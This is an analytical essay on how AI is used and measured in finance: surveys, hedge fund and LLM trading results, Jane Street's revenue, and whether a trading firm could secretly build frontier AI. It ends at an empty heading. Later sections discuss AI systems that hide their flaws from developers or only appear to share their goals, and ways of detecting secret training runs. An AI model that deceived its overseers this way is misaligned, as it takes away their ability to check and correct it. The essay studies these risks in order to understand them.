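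Deciding which models count as AI is a bigger problem in finance than in most industries. A lender may decide who gets a loan with logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of facts about the applicant into a probability of repayment. Lenders used it long before anyone called it machine learning, so one bank might report it as AI and another might not. Few of the uses in the Bank of England survey involved foundation models, so a bank could have counted as an AI user without having a chatbot. The survey of American workers avoids this problem by asking only about generative AI, but that excludes nearly everything a trading firm does with its GPUs.

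Some respondents also have reasons to overstate or understate their AI use. Allen suggests that senior executives may feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency. That pressure is probably strong at investment funds, whose investors now ask about AI before investing. A firm answering its regulator might understate its use to avoid attention, so it's hard to tell which way the Bank of England's figure is biased. Employees may hide their use from managers, although Allen doubts that this still explains much of the difference between surveys.

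Payment records avoid both the exaggeration and the hiding. In *AI adoption in 2026*, Benaich (2026) reports that 55.9% of the American businesses in data from the payments company Ramp bought an AI product or service in September 2026. But these records leave out free tools and anything a firm builds itself, so they would miss a trading firm that had trained hundreds of its own models and bought nothing. They would also count a trading firm that bought only one chatbot subscription.

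### What banks and insurers use AI for

Firms in the Bank of England survey saw the greatest benefits in data analysis, combating fraud and money laundering, and cybersecurity, according to Financial Reporter's *75% of financial services firms using AI*. Trading isn't on that list, although it is why a few firms buy so many chips.

Fraud detection shows how much banks can automate. When someone pays by card, a model compares the amount, place and time with the customer's earlier payments and scores the risk of fraud. If the score is too high, a program blocks the payment or asks the customer to confirm it. The shop is waiting, so no employee could check each payment first. Banks have used neural networks for this since the 1990s.

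There is more time to check for money laundering. A model picks out suspicious transfers, and an investigator normally decides whether to report them to the authorities. In lending, a program may approve a small loan by itself if the predicted risk is low enough, while an employee decides on a large business loan, using the model's estimate as one piece of evidence. Insurers use similar models to set prices and to pick out claims that need a closer look.

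Generative AI has added many office tasks to these older uses. Bonney and colleagues found that, among American firms in all industries whose workers use generative AI, 85% use it for writing or editing, 50% for finding information or technical help and 47% for analysing documents. Banks do a lot of all three, and their programmers can use the same models to write code. TechInformed, a technology news site, describes chatbot usage data in which financial and tax work and market research were more common in finance and insurance than in other industries. The industries differed more in which tasks people tried than in how many of their messages were about those tasks. The data give some idea of what finance workers use chatbots for, but don't show that they use them more than other people do. Data from AI labs also can't include trading models, which run on the trading firms' own systems.

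### How many decisions AI makes alone

According to the Bank of England's figures, 55% of AI uses involved some automated decision-making, including the 2% of uses that were fully autonomous. In the other 45%, AI only gave people information, such as a summary or a forecast. A person therefore still had a part in about 96% of the uses where AI made some decisions.

A fraud model that blocks thousands of payments a day counts as one use, and so does a tool that drafts a monthly report. The 2% could therefore include most of the decisions AI makes in British finance, or very few of them. The figures are also a poor guide to the stakes of each decision, since blocking a £20 payment and selling a billion pounds of bonds could both be fully autonomous.

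The survey is also two years old. AI agents, which carry out a series of steps on their own, have become much more capable since then, so the share of fully autonomous uses may well be higher now. Nearly half of the firms using AI said in 2024 that they only partly understood it, a reason to be careful about giving it more authority. Some of that ignorance comes from buying systems whose suppliers keep the inner workings private.

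Nobody seems to have asked firms in other industries the same question, so it isn't clear whether finance gives AI more authority than they do. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* has the nearest American figure, on how AI changes people's tasks. It reports that in 66% of the firms that use AI, the technology only helps people with work they already do. A firm could give that answer even if its AI made some minor decisions, so the 66% and the Bank of England's 45% measure different things.

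### Why heavy use is weak evidence of leading development

Finance's figures for AI use rise when 200,000 JPMorgan employees get access to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but those AI labs developed the models. The information industry's lead in AI use is slightly better evidence that its firms develop AI, because the industry includes many of the companies that make AI software. Most of its businesses, however, are also only customers.

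Even if the finance industry as a whole made little use of AI, a financial firm could still be a leading developer. Only a few dozen trading firms have large GPU clusters, far too few to affect a percentage for all of American finance. If Jane Street and a small insurance agency both answered the Census survey, each would count as a single yes, even if the agency had only used a chatbot to write an advertisement.

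## What investment returns show about the quality of the AI

A firm's profits might reveal an unusually good trading model that a survey of AI use can't detect, because a firm that forecasts prices better than its rivals should earn more from trading against them. But many other things also affect profits, and the firms with the most chips disclose the least about their results.

### Hedge funds that say they trade with AI

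*The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management* (Chen, Sialm and Xu, 2026) compares hedge funds that trade with AI to those that don't. It uses more than 116,000 disclosures that investment advisers, the companies that run funds, filed with the US securities regulator between 2012 and 2024. A large language model sorted the filings by how much the adviser relies on AI. At one extreme the AI itself decides what to buy and sell, and at the other the adviser mentions AI only in a warning about risks.

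To measure performance, the researchers similarly sorted 7,896 US hedge funds by their strategy descriptions, using a commercial database covering 2005 to 2024. They counted a fund as AI-driven only if it described using AI to predict prices and generate trading signals, not just to summarise company reports.

Before 2017, AI-driven funds earned about 50 basis points (0.5 percentage points) a month more than other funds, or roughly 6 percentage points a year, according to the NBER summary. The advantage shrank by about 6 basis points each year, and after 2017 it was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Funds that had adopted AI early lost their advantage too.

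AI-driven funds also beat "sibling" funds run by the same adviser, by about 35 basis points a month, or 4% a year. Siblings share an adviser's reputation and much of its equipment, so the gap can't be due only to better advisers using AI. But an adviser may put its best people on the AI fund. The siblings may also trade different things, since most AI-driven funds follow macro strategies, which bet on currencies, interest rates and whole markets. The 35 basis points also seem to be an average over many years, so the advantage today could be much smaller.

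The decline after 2017 doesn't mean the AI got worse. If every fund's forecasts improve equally, none of them earns more. The comparison group has probably changed as well, because many funds that never mention AI in their descriptions now use machine learning somewhere in their trading.

The researchers also found that the returns of two AI-driven funds had an average correlation of 0.021, compared with 0.124 for two other funds of the same strategy type. If an investor spread money equally over a very large number of equally risky funds, the portfolio's returns would fluctuate about 14% as much as a single fund's at the AI-driven funds' correlation, and about 35% as much at the others'. These percentages are the square roots of the average correlations.

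The NBER paper takes the low correlation as a sign that AI-driven funds use diverse methods. But the correlation would also be low if their returns were mostly luck. The finding also depends on how correlation is measured. The paper's 2025 version reported that AI-driven funds moved together *more* than other funds did. The choice of comparison group may explain the reversal. Macro funds look similar to one another when compared with hedge funds of every kind, but not necessarily when compared with other macro funds.

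### Which funds the data leave out

Funds' descriptions of themselves are unreliable evidence of how much they use AI. A manager who wants to attract investors may mention machine learning that hardly affects the trades, while one who wants to protect a valuable method may leave it out. Job advertisements are unreliable too. Hu's *Are AI and Big Data Creating Competitive Advantages* (SMU, 2025) points out that many funds hire people with AI skills for marketing or to improve their customer platforms. The study instead looks for evidence of AI in what funds buy and sell.

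Missing returns from funds that close are a more serious problem. Hedge funds choose whether to report to commercial databases, and a failing fund may stop reporting before its worst months. Suppose 100 AI-driven funds have no skill, so their yearly excess returns average zero, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If the worst 20 drop out without reporting that year's returns, the other 80 will appear to have beaten the market by an average of about 3.5 percentage points, or 29 basis points a month. If sibling funds drop out equally often, the two errors cancel. But if only 10 siblings in 100 drop out, AI will seem to add 13 basis points a month.

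Some of the best funds are also missing from the databases. Renaissance's Medallion fund is closed to outside investors, so it has no reason to advertise its returns there. *Institutional Hedge Funds* (2025) compares the coverage of several databases by starting from funds that have filed disclosures with the regulator, but it still has to drop any fund whose past returns aren't available.

AI-driven funds made up about 2.7% of the hedge funds in Chen and colleagues' sample in 2023, and managed about $12 billion in 2024. If that $12 billion had earned an extra 35 basis points a month, the gain would have been about $500 million a year. Jane Street's trading revenue in 2025 was nearly 80 times that. The database doesn't cover proprietary trading firms like Jane Street, so its returns can't show how good those firms' models are.

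Results for other kinds of fund are mixed. *Generative AI and Asset Management* finds that hedge funds that adopted generative AI earned 2% to 4% a year more than those that didn't, while other investors gained nothing. Azar (2025), in *Discussion of “Assessing the Performance of AI-Labelled Portfolios” by Praxmarer and Simon*, summarises a study in which mutual funds that advertise their use of AI did about as well as similar funds without AI and failed to beat the market. So AI may mainly help investors who already have good data and staff. The hedge funds quickest to adopt generative AI may also have already been better run.

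### Models that remember the past

Outsiders can't test Jane Street's trading models, but they can ask a general-purpose model to pick shares. They usually can't judge its skill by giving it old news and prices and calculating how much money it would have made, because its training text covers what happened next.

In *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, Sury describes a trading strategy developed by a group of students in his finance course at the University of Texas. It "predicted" Nvidia's 2023 rise almost perfectly, but failed when the students moved the test period just past the end of the model's training data. Sury also cites "Profit Mirage", a paper in which the best trading agents lost at least half their performance when tested on later data.

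His conclusion that more parameters and better prompts won't fix this seems too strong. A larger model may have memorized more of the past, but it may also reason better about news outside its training data, and only a test on new data can distinguish the two effects.

His students reduce the problem by having the model score the language of a company's conference call instead of making a forecast. For example, the model might check whether the finance chief's prepared remarks contradict the answers to questions. The students can then test separately whether the scores predict returns. The model may still have read later commentary on the call, particularly if the company is large.

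*StockBench* (2025) therefore requires any trading test to use uncontaminated data. But that leaves little data. If a lab releases a model in January and replaces it in July, researchers have at most six months of results.

Six months of returns depend heavily on luck. Researchers usually report the risk-adjusted return as a Sharpe ratio, and the standard error of a yearly Sharpe ratio is roughly 1/√T, where T is the number of years of data. A model with a true ratio of 1, which would be very good, needs about four years of data for that ratio to be two standard errors above zero. With three months of data, the standard error is about 2.

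### Language models trading live

*NextFund* (2026) shows how unstable short investment records are. It followed eight models through the first half of 2026. All eight lost money on American shares in the first quarter, and Kimi-K2.6 lost the least, at 2.89%. In the second quarter, Qwen3.5-Flash had the highest return, 12.23%, while GPT-5.4-Mini had the highest Sharpe ratio, 3.16. The rankings also differed in China and Hong Kong.

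Luck could explain most of the 3.16 ratio, even though it is far above the US stock market's long-run ratio of roughly 0.4. If eight models had no skill and their results were independent, we would expect the best one to reach about 2.8 in a single quarter. The market's rebound during the quarter also helped.

Other tests also rank models differently from general benchmarks. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) had models trade American shares and bet on Polymarket, a prediction market. The models that people rated best in general conversation didn't trade best. In *CLQT* (2026), the most capable model overall didn't have the best Sharpe ratio. One version of Qwen3 completed only five of the 26 rounds, so its ratio came from a small and unrepresentative part of the year. Trading may be a separate skill, but records this short would jumble the rankings even if it weren't.

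The models in *AStockArena* (2026) returned between −3.59% and 10.84% trading Chinese shares. Buying equal amounts of the shares and holding them returned 1.66%, and an index of large Shanghai companies lost 1.87%. GPT-5.1 beat the index because it never traded. *AStockArena* also audited the decisions behind the trades and found gaps in 52% of GPT-5.2's, the lowest share, and 91% of Claude Haiku 4.5's. A model that makes money on badly reasoned trades has probably been lucky.

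*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest record of LLM agents trading with real money. Users funded 3,505 accounts whose agents traded cryptocurrencies for 21 days, and a second group of over 500 agents traded crypto derivatives that summer. Neither group predicted the direction of prices well enough to have an edge. The typical agent in the second group took positions five times the size of its stake, whether markets were calm or volatile. At that size, a 20% fall wipes out the stake. Barton and colleagues also gave several frontier models the same 416 real situations and found no statistically significant difference in the quality of their decisions.

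The negative result is credible because DX Research Group, which ran the experiment, develops trading agents and would have benefited from finding an edge. But the first group traded memecoins, which are cryptocurrencies based on jokes, and failing to predict their prices is weak evidence about the ability to predict Microsoft's share price.

*Financial Language Models as Applied Artificial Intelligence Systems for News-Based Trading* (2026) reports much better results from a narrower use. The researchers had language models judge whether news about a company was good or bad, then simulated buying shares of companies with good news and betting against those with bad news. Between June 2024 and January 2026, the portfolio based on Meta's Llama 3 gained 180% after trading costs, with a Sharpe ratio of 2.85, while the Nasdaq index gained 35%. Meta had released Llama 3 in April 2024, so training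 data from the test period can't explain the original model's success.

The published figures aren't quite consistent, though. A simpler method that counts positive and negative words has an average return of 0.08% a day, which should have added up to a gain of about 30% over those twenty months. The table shows a loss of 9%, possibly because the daily averages leave out some of the costs. If so, Llama 3's Sharpe ratio would be nearer 2.2, which is still excellent. But the study sent no real orders, and a large fund's purchases would have moved the prices.

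### Optiver's exam for interns

Luck affects exercises with known right answers much less than it affects investment returns. Optiver, a Dutch trading firm, gave language models the exam it gives its interns and a mock assessment for traders with six months' experience. Optiver's *Where AI trading models work (and where they still fall short)* reports that the models scored about the same as interns, whose median score was 61%. The models could calculate a fair value and explain why a market maker should be wary of well-informed customers.

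The models did worse than Optiver's traders in the six-month simulation. A typical model adjusted its price after new information, made a trade and then ignored the next piece. Some models correctly identified a customer as better informed but still traded with that customer at a price with an expected loss.

The models were also too cautious. A bet with a 60% chance of winning $10 and a 40% chance of losing $10 is worth $2 on average, so a model that stakes half as much gives up an average of $1 per bet. Caution is sometimes sensible, because a trader who stakes too much can go broke even on good bets, but Optiver's testers thought the models were staking less than the best amount.

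Optiver hires and trains traders, so it may be inclined to find that they still have an edge. But the mistakes it reports are specific enough to be believable, and *Market-Bench* (Srivastava, Jung and Mateega, 2025) found similar problems in thirteen models, which could write working programs to test simple trading strategies but struggled to reason about prices, inventory and risk. Newer models did better than older ones on both of Optiver's tests, so the traders' edge may not last.

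Some large funds use language models for other work. According to Sury, the London fund manager Man Group has a system that drafts the reasoning for possible trades, and at Bridgewater a portfolio manager has to approve any trade the firm's system suggests. Neither use requires the model to forecast prices better than the market.

### What Jane Street's revenue proves

Jane Street earned $39.6 billion in net trading revenue in 2025, before paying staff and other costs, or about $11 million per employee. Bloomberg's *Jane Street Snatches Wall Street Crown With Record-Breaking Haul* (2026) reports that $15.5 billion of it came in the last quarter. JPMorgan made $35.8 billion from trading that year, while Hudson River Trading and Citadel Securities made about $12.3 billion and $12.2 billion, according to Hedgeweek's *Jane Street outpaces rivals with record $40bn trading haul*.

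Part of Jane Street's revenue came from its stakes in private companies and funds, not its trading models. Bloomberg's *Jane Street’s Trading Haul Juiced by Surging Bet on Anthropic* (2025) reported that these stakes added about $830 million in the third quarter, most of it from Anthropic. The Anthropic shares it bought from FTX had gained about $4.9 billion by June 2026. Even if the entire gain had come in 2025, it would have been only an eighth of that year's revenue. The firm has other stakes, but trading probably still brought in most of its revenue.

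The firm's consistency is better evidence of skill than the total. July 2026 was its first month of negative trading revenue since 2016, so it had at least 114 positive months in a row. If monthly results followed a bell curve, a firm would need a Sharpe ratio of nearly 9 to have an even chance of such a run. Luck can't explain that, but a market maker can have an advantage without having the best AI.

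Order flow, the stream of customers' orders that reaches a firm, is one such advantage. A market maker that mostly trades with well-informed hedge funds needs much better forecasts to earn as much as one whose customers are mostly pension funds. Speed is another, because a firm that reacts first can profit from a very simple forecast.

Capital also affects profits. Jane Street trades with its own money and can hold positions through turbulent periods when an investment fund might have to sell. With twice the capital and the same forecasts, it could earn up to twice as much if its larger orders didn't move prices too far against it.

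Volatile markets also make forecasts more valuable. If prices typically move twice as far, a forecast with the same correlation with those moves is worth twice as much. Trading revenue rose across Wall Street in 2025, including at banks with far less computing power for trading than Jane Street. Citadel Securities' revenue rose 25%, Sen reported for Reuters.

Jane Street's loss in July 2026 shows how much risk can contribute to returns. The firm lost roughly $15 billion that month, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in *Jane Street lost $15 billion in its first down month* (Doherty, Natarajan and Benitez, 2026). Part of the loss came from its investment in Situational Awareness, a hedge fund that had borrowed heavily to bet on AI companies. The firm also lost money on Asian shares. It had bought options to protect itself against a sudden crash, but they worked badly because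 AI shares fell gradually through the month, according to Hedgeweek's *AI sell-off and Situational Awareness exposures*.

After the loss, Jane Street's revenue so far that year was about 25% below its late-June peak. If the $15 billion loss accounts for the whole fall, revenue had reached about $60 billion by late June. It had been $16.1 billion at the end of March, so the firm would have earned about $44 billion in three months, more than in all of 2025. Forecasts don't improve that much in a quarter, so a likelier reason is that Jane Street owned many assets that were rising in price, including some of the Asian shares that fell in July.

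Situational Awareness shows why returns are a poor way to judge a fund's AI. It told investors that it had gained 439% in the first half of 2026, then lost about 67% in July, according to PPC Land's *Jane Street loses $15bn as leveraged AI bets collapse in July*. People call it an AI hedge fund because it invests in AI companies, and its success didn't require a trading model.

The loss isn't evidence that Jane Street's short-term models are bad either. Turner Batty, a partner, wrote to staff that the firm had kept improving its short-term strategies and that this trading "seems more profitable than ever." He was trying to reassure people after a terrible month, but his claim is plausible, because a model that forecasts the next minute can work well while long-term investments collapse.

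The best sign that machine learning is raising profits comes from slightly slower trading. Jane Street's profit more than doubled to $10.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Sen credits this partly to machine-driven strategies that hold positions for several minutes to several days, which gives a firm time to run large models before deciding. He also credits Jane Street's stakes in Anthropic and CoreWeave, but doesn't say how much each factor contributed.

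### Who forecasts prices best

Financial firms probably lead in AI for trading. The language models that outsiders have tested show no reliable edge in live trading, and the large ones are too slow for most of what a market maker does. AI labs also lack the records that trading firms keep of their own orders and customers, and don't appear to be trying to compete in market making. A specialised system that has made money for years against capable rivals is very likely better at forecasting prices than a general-purpose model with little training for the job.

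It's much harder to tell which financial firm is ahead in AI. Jane Street's revenue in 2025 was more than three times Hudson River Trading's. Yet Hudson River Trading says that large networks have completely replaced its older methods, while Jane Street still relies on traders' judgement on extreme days. Differences in capital, customers and risk explain the revenue gap more easily than differences in the quality of the firms' AI.

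A firm can measure its own progress by comparing the forecasts of an old and a new model on the same data. Outsiders don't see those forecasts, and they may not see the firm's profits either. The July loss became public only because Jane Street had to tell new lenders about it. The refinancing moved its debt to a smaller group of private lenders, so fewer people will receive its regular financial reports.

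A regulator with records of every order could judge the quality of a firm's AI better than someone who sees only its returns. It could check how prices moved after each firm's trades, and compare firms that traded the same shares at about the same time. If it looked only at positions held for an hour or more, a few microseconds of extra speed would hardly affect the results. Customer orders could still distort them, since a market maker often buys only because somebody else wants to sell.

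## Whether a trading firm could be ahead in secret

Because trading firms reveal so little, outsiders could easily fail to notice if one had also built a very capable general-purpose model. Some people think the first such model would appear in exactly that kind of place. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. A trading firm can turn intelligence into money without any customers, so it never has to show its best system to anyone.
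2. It earns more if its rivals don't know what the system can do.
3. It pays for research out of its own profits and publishes little.
4. So the first very capable AI might already be running at a trading firm without anyone outside knowing.

Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, has made a similar argument. In his 2024 version, traders would be the first to notice a very capable AI, because their strategies would stop working. He returned to the idea in March 2026, in a post quoted in gentic.news' *Wharton Professor Argues First AGI Would Be Kept Secret* (2026), an AI-generated article. He wrote that the fastest way to make money from a superhuman AI would be in financial markets, and that its developer would "almost certainly keep it quiet for as long as they could". He thought the developer would earn more this way than by selling access to the model.

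But Mollick's post is about "the first lab" to build such a system, and an AI lab can trade too. The Effective Altruism Forum post *speculating on secret intelligence explosions* suggests that a lab could pay for secret research by giving quant firms limited access to its models, or by competing with those firms. Mannix (2026), in *New LLMs are proving to be surprisingly good quants*, reports that general-purpose models have improved enough at mathematics to plausibly help with quant research. A lab would still need market data, fast connections and credit, but it could buy most of these or find a partner that has them. The argument is therefore no reason to expect the first very capable AI at a trading firm rather than at a lab. Labs also have more computing power and already work on general ability.

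Trading firms have an advantage in funding. One reason AI labs don't work in secret, according to the forum post, is that their investors want to see user growth. By the post's rough guess, a secret project to automate AI research might cost $10 billion to $100 billion. Jane Street could cover the low end of that range with one year's trading revenue.

### How much a better forecast can earn

Access to a strong model doesn't guarantee trading profits. According to *AI-Driven Hedge Fund Spends $49,315 a Day On Claude* (Duprey, 2026), Situational Awareness, the hedge fund that collapsed in July 2026, spends about $18 million a year on Anthropic's Claude and still lost 65% in a quarter. The loss is weak evidence about what a superhuman system could do, since the fund had borrowed heavily and its rivals can rent Claude too.

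The size of the market is a more general limit. When a firm buys a lot of shares, its own orders push the price up, an effect called price impact. On average it roughly follows a square-root law:

price impact ≈ daily volatility × √(size of the order ÷ volume traded that day)

Suppose a share's daily volatility, the size of its typical daily price movement, is 2%, and a firm's model predicts that the share will rise by 0.3%. If the firm buys 10% of the day's volume, it pushes the price up by 2% × √0.1, or about 0.6%, which is twice the predicted gain. The firm buys some of the shares before the price has risen that far, but if the price follows the same formula during the purchase, the firm still pays an average of 0.42% above the starting price, more than the 0.3% it hoped to gain.

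The full law has a coefficient, which this example sets to one. In *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, Sato and Kanazawa (2024) studied eight years of trades by every account in every liquid share on the Tokyo Stock Exchange. They found an average coefficient of 0.84, which lowers the impact in this example to 0.53%. *The Inelastic Market Hypothesis* (2021) gives a coefficient of about 0.5 for American shares, which lowers the impact to 0.32%. With an impact of 0.32%, the firm pays an average of 0.21% extra and keeps a gain of 0.09%, though selling the shares could easily cost more than that.

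Buying more slowly doesn't seem to reduce an order's impact on the price. *The "double" square-root law* (2025), which uses the same Tokyo data, finds that the impact doesn't depend on how long the order takes. Skill may not reduce it much either. Sato and Kanazawa measured 1,293 active traders separately and found the same square-root law, within statistical error.

The firm can trade less, however. If it buys a fraction q of the day's volume, its profit as a share of that volume is

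q × (0.3% − ⅔ × 2% × √q),

which is highest when q is 2.25%. For a share with $1 billion of daily volume, the firm would buy $22.5 million worth and make $22,500, before the cost of selling. If it could do this every trading day in shares with a combined volume of $500 billion, it would make about $2.8 billion a year. That is only about 7% of Jane Street's trading revenue in 2025, and the forecast is already very good. It implies a correlation of about 0.15 with daily price movements, compared with the 0.02 in the earlier example.

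The highest possible profit rises with the cube of the predicted gain, so a model that predicted gains of 0.6% could make eight times as much, or about $22.5 billion a year. Mollick could therefore be right that a superhuman system would make a fortune, even though a slightly better one would not. But to make that much, the firm would have to buy 9% of the volume in all those shares every day. The law may not hold at that scale because, according to *The Inelastic Market Hypothesis*, it applies only to trades that are a fairly small fraction of the volume. Other traders would also start to avoid selling to a buyer that was nearly always right.

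A market maker faces a different limit, because it can't do more business than its customers' orders allow.

Mollick's warning sign, trading strategies that stop working, would be hard to interpret because ordinary competition also causes it. Many traders losing to one unidentified winner would be stronger evidence of a secret lead. Jane Street and High-Flyer's funds both lost heavily in July 2026, but nobody has identified a trader who took the other side, and falling AI shares explain much of Jane Street's loss.

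### Traces of a hidden project

To match OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025, a trading firm would have needed about 700,000 Blackwell chips. If each chip used as much power as those in Meta's cluster, together they would draw about 1.25 gigawatts, more than fifty times the capacity of XTX's building in Finland. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that only about 500 data centres worldwide exceed 10 megawatts, so a 1.25-gigawatt site would stand out. A firm could split the chips among many sites, but it would still have to buy the chips and electricity from suppliers.

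Smaller sites are easier to miss. Satellites can reliably find data centres down to about 10 megawatts, enough for 10,000 H100s, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). A site that size fits in a fairly small building but needs cooling towers, which small buildings rarely have. One with 1,000 H100s can use the same sort of chillers as a supermarket. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if the owner is trying to hide them. They also report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners, and they think researchers could trace all but around a million of the rest.

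Jane Street wouldn't need to hide a building, though, because it could train a general-purpose model in the data centre it showed to Dwarkesh Patel. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) finds that a power meter outside the operator's control can detect the repeating pattern of chips training in step, and that hiding this pattern is expensive. But the meter detects only the pattern, and a trading firm trains price models constantly, so the meter probably couldn't show that one of the training runs was for a language model.

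Contracts and staff are more likely to reveal a firm's secret lead. 桦林舞王 describes Jane Street as doing almost no publicity, yet the article reports its CoreWeave contract, its trading revenue and a private AI portfolio worth about $20 billion. Staff also move so often between trading firms and AI labs that somebody who had worked on a secret frontier model would probably end up at a competitor.

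*speculating on secret intelligence explosions* argues that AI could solve the staffing problem, because a few people could direct thousands of AI workers, which can't leave the building and are easy to monitor. This would make secrecy easier only once AI can do most of the research. A trading firm that rented its AI workers from Anthropic would probably not be ahead of Anthropic.

The best remaining case for a hidden lead is that a firm might have found a method that needs far fewer chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes AI research as harder to detect than past weapons programmes, partly because it needs relatively few chips. Even if Jane Street had as many GPUs as it could have had in May 2026, it would have needed methods about 3.5 times as efficient as OpenAI's to match the half of OpenAI's computing that went into research and training. An improvement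 of that size is possible, but the firm would have had to find it while using most of its chips to forecast prices, and training a model on prices more efficiently doesn't make it general.

### What would count as evidence

If a trading firm did have a secret frontier model, outsiders might notice some of the following.

| Observation | Seen by early December 2026? |
|---|---|
| A trading firm hires people to build language models from scratch | Yes, at Hudson River Trading |
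| A trading firm buys far more chips than most of its rivals | Yes, at Jane Street |
| A trading firm puts most of its chips in one huge cluster | No. Jane Street is spreading its GPUs over several sites |
| Many top researchers join one firm and hardly any leave | No. People move in both directions |
| A firm sells its stakes in AI labs and stops renting their models | No known case |
| One firm profits in many unrelated markets, even when conditions change suddenly | No. Jane Street lost about $15 billion in July 2026 |
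| Many traders lose to the same unidentified winner | No known case |
| A firm produces software or research that no public model could | No known case |

The two positive observations are weak evidence, because firms that only want better price forecasts also hire language researchers and buy chips. Suppose every firm with a secret frontier model would do both, and so would half of the large trading firms without one. Seeing both would double the odds that a firm has such a model, for example from 1:100 to 1:50.

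The missing observations all count against a hidden lead, but some are stronger evidence than others. Firms don't publish a list of the models they rent, so outsiders could easily miss a cancelled subscription. They would be much more likely to notice if a firm had hired dozens of well-known researchers.

### Kokotajlo's case against secrecy

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* that nobody should develop AGI in secret. He is writing about AI labs, and he guesses that they usually announce a new ability three to nine months after they first have it. He expects them to keep AGI secret for longer.

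During that time, only a few dozen people would be responsible for checking whether the system was trustworthy, and a similarly small group would decide which of their warnings to take seriously. Many flaws stay visible until somebody fixes them, but Kokotajlo expects that in a hurried project, at least a few will lead the system to hide them. Once the system is more capable than its developers and has wide access to their computers, one such flaw could be catastrophic. Even if the system worked as intended, the few people who controlled it would have unprecedented power.

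Kokotajlo used to think openness was dangerous because it would make developers race. He now believes they are racing about as hard as they can anyway. He also expects the Chinese government to find out what American labs are doing even if the American public doesn't, just as the Soviet Union knew more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did.

He wants labs to publish the scores of their best internal models once those models reach a certain level, along with a case that they are safe. He would also give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to every model a lab uses internally. He wouldn't publish the model weights, because terrorists could use them.

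His argument applies at least as strongly to a trading firm with a general-purpose model, because the firm has no customers who might notice that something was wrong. It applies much less to a model that only predicts prices, which cannot deliberately mislead its developers. Openness would also cost a trading firm more than it would cost a lab. If ten thousand people could use the firm's best model to forecast prices, the forecasts would soon be worthless.

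The strongest reply is that openness can make developers less careful. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models several teams that can each go faster by skimping on safety. In the model, the danger increases as the teams learn more about one another's capabilities. A team that discovers a rival close behind has a reason to take more risks. Published results can also show rivals which research is worth copying. If Kokotajlo is right that everyone is already racing as fast as they can, knowing more about rivals will have little effect on how careful developers are, but copying could still speed up the whole field.

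*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies a different kind of information: whether a rival has stopped. In its model, two firms develop a technology that becomes more dangerous as it advances, and each would eventually like to stop if the other did. If a firm learns only slowly that its rival has stopped, both may continue until disaster strikes. If firms learn this quickly enough, both always stop eventually. But learning faster can backfire when each firm suspects that the other will never stop, because it makes waiting for the other to stop first more attractive.

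The two models are compatible. Publishing test scores may intensify a race, while a reliable way to check that rivals have stopped training may help end it. Kokotajlo's proposals mostly provide information like test scores. A trading firm with a secret frontier model would undermine checks on training, because the labs could verify that they had all stopped without knowing that the trading firm was still training.

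## Whether a leading trading firm would have reason to invest in safety

If a trading firm took the lead in general-purpose AI, its owners would want the system to work, and unpredictable software is usually bad for business. So even a firm that cared only about money might fund a good deal of safety research. In October 2020, an AI safety researcher and another participant in an online discussion disagreed about whether this reasoning holds for a trading firm.

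### The argument from capped losses

The researcher assumed that a company has to make a very powerful model reliable and aligned (pursuing what its developers want) before it can earn much from it. The researcher thought problems with reliability and alignment might delay powerful AI by three to eight years.

The objector replied that a company can profit from a system it barely understands if it has a training signal that closely tracks money and a limit on what bad decisions can cost. A social media company has such a signal in the time people spend on its site. A trading firm has its net income, and it can limit its losses by letting a new system control only a small part of its money.

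Suppose the firm gives a system 1% of its capital. However badly the system trades, the firm loses at most that 1%, so it has little commercial reason to find out why the system behaves as it does. As long as the system makes money on average, the firm profits from making it more capable. A system that only appeared to share the firm's goals would earn just as much while the appearance lasted. The true downside might include a catastrophe for everyone, but the firm need not suffer a large loss before then, so research that ignores safety may never look like a bad investment.

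The researcher answered that logistic regression makes money too, and it hardly means anything to ask whether logistic regression is aligned. The worry was about transformative AI, which would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did and whose downside is almost certainly unlimited. The researcher couldn't see how a trading system would have effects of that size. It would have to be a nearly all-knowing superintelligence, and its builders would have to be so mistaken about it that they still believed their losses were capped. Both conditions seemed unlikely to the researcher.

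That answer works well for trading models, which cannot transform the world however much money they make. But a firm that judges its system correctly can still spend too little on safety if it ignores losses that fall on other people.

In an invented example, a more capable system would earn a trading firm $2 billion a year. The firm lets it trade with $500 million and sees a 10% chance of losing it all, an expected loss of $50 million. Everyone at the firm also agrees that each year there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe that kills all eight billion people and destroys the firm, which is worth $100 billion. The catastrophe adds only $10 million to the firm's own expected loss, so the system is still worth $1.94 billion a year to it. The expected loss to humanity is $800 billion, even if each life is valued at only $1 million.

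A safety project that cost $100 million and halved the risk would save the firm $5 million and everybody else about $400 billion. A firm interested only in profit would turn it down even if it understood the technology correctly.

On the same figures, the objector's argument fails if the firm puts the yearly risk above about 2%. Its expected loss would then exceed the system's profit, and even a completely selfish owner would want either safety research or a halt. Owners presumably also want to stay alive, which gives them a reason beyond profit to reduce the risk.

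A firm might not estimate the risk to be that high. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019), Shah, an AI safety researcher, gave an "extremely rough" guess of a 90% chance that advanced AI wouldn't turn against humanity and cause its extinction, even without extra effort from people worried about the long-term future. The other 10% covers every developer over many years. The risk from one firm in one year could easily be under 2%, so a firm could accept an estimate like Shah's and still find that safety research didn't pay.

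### What general-purpose agents change

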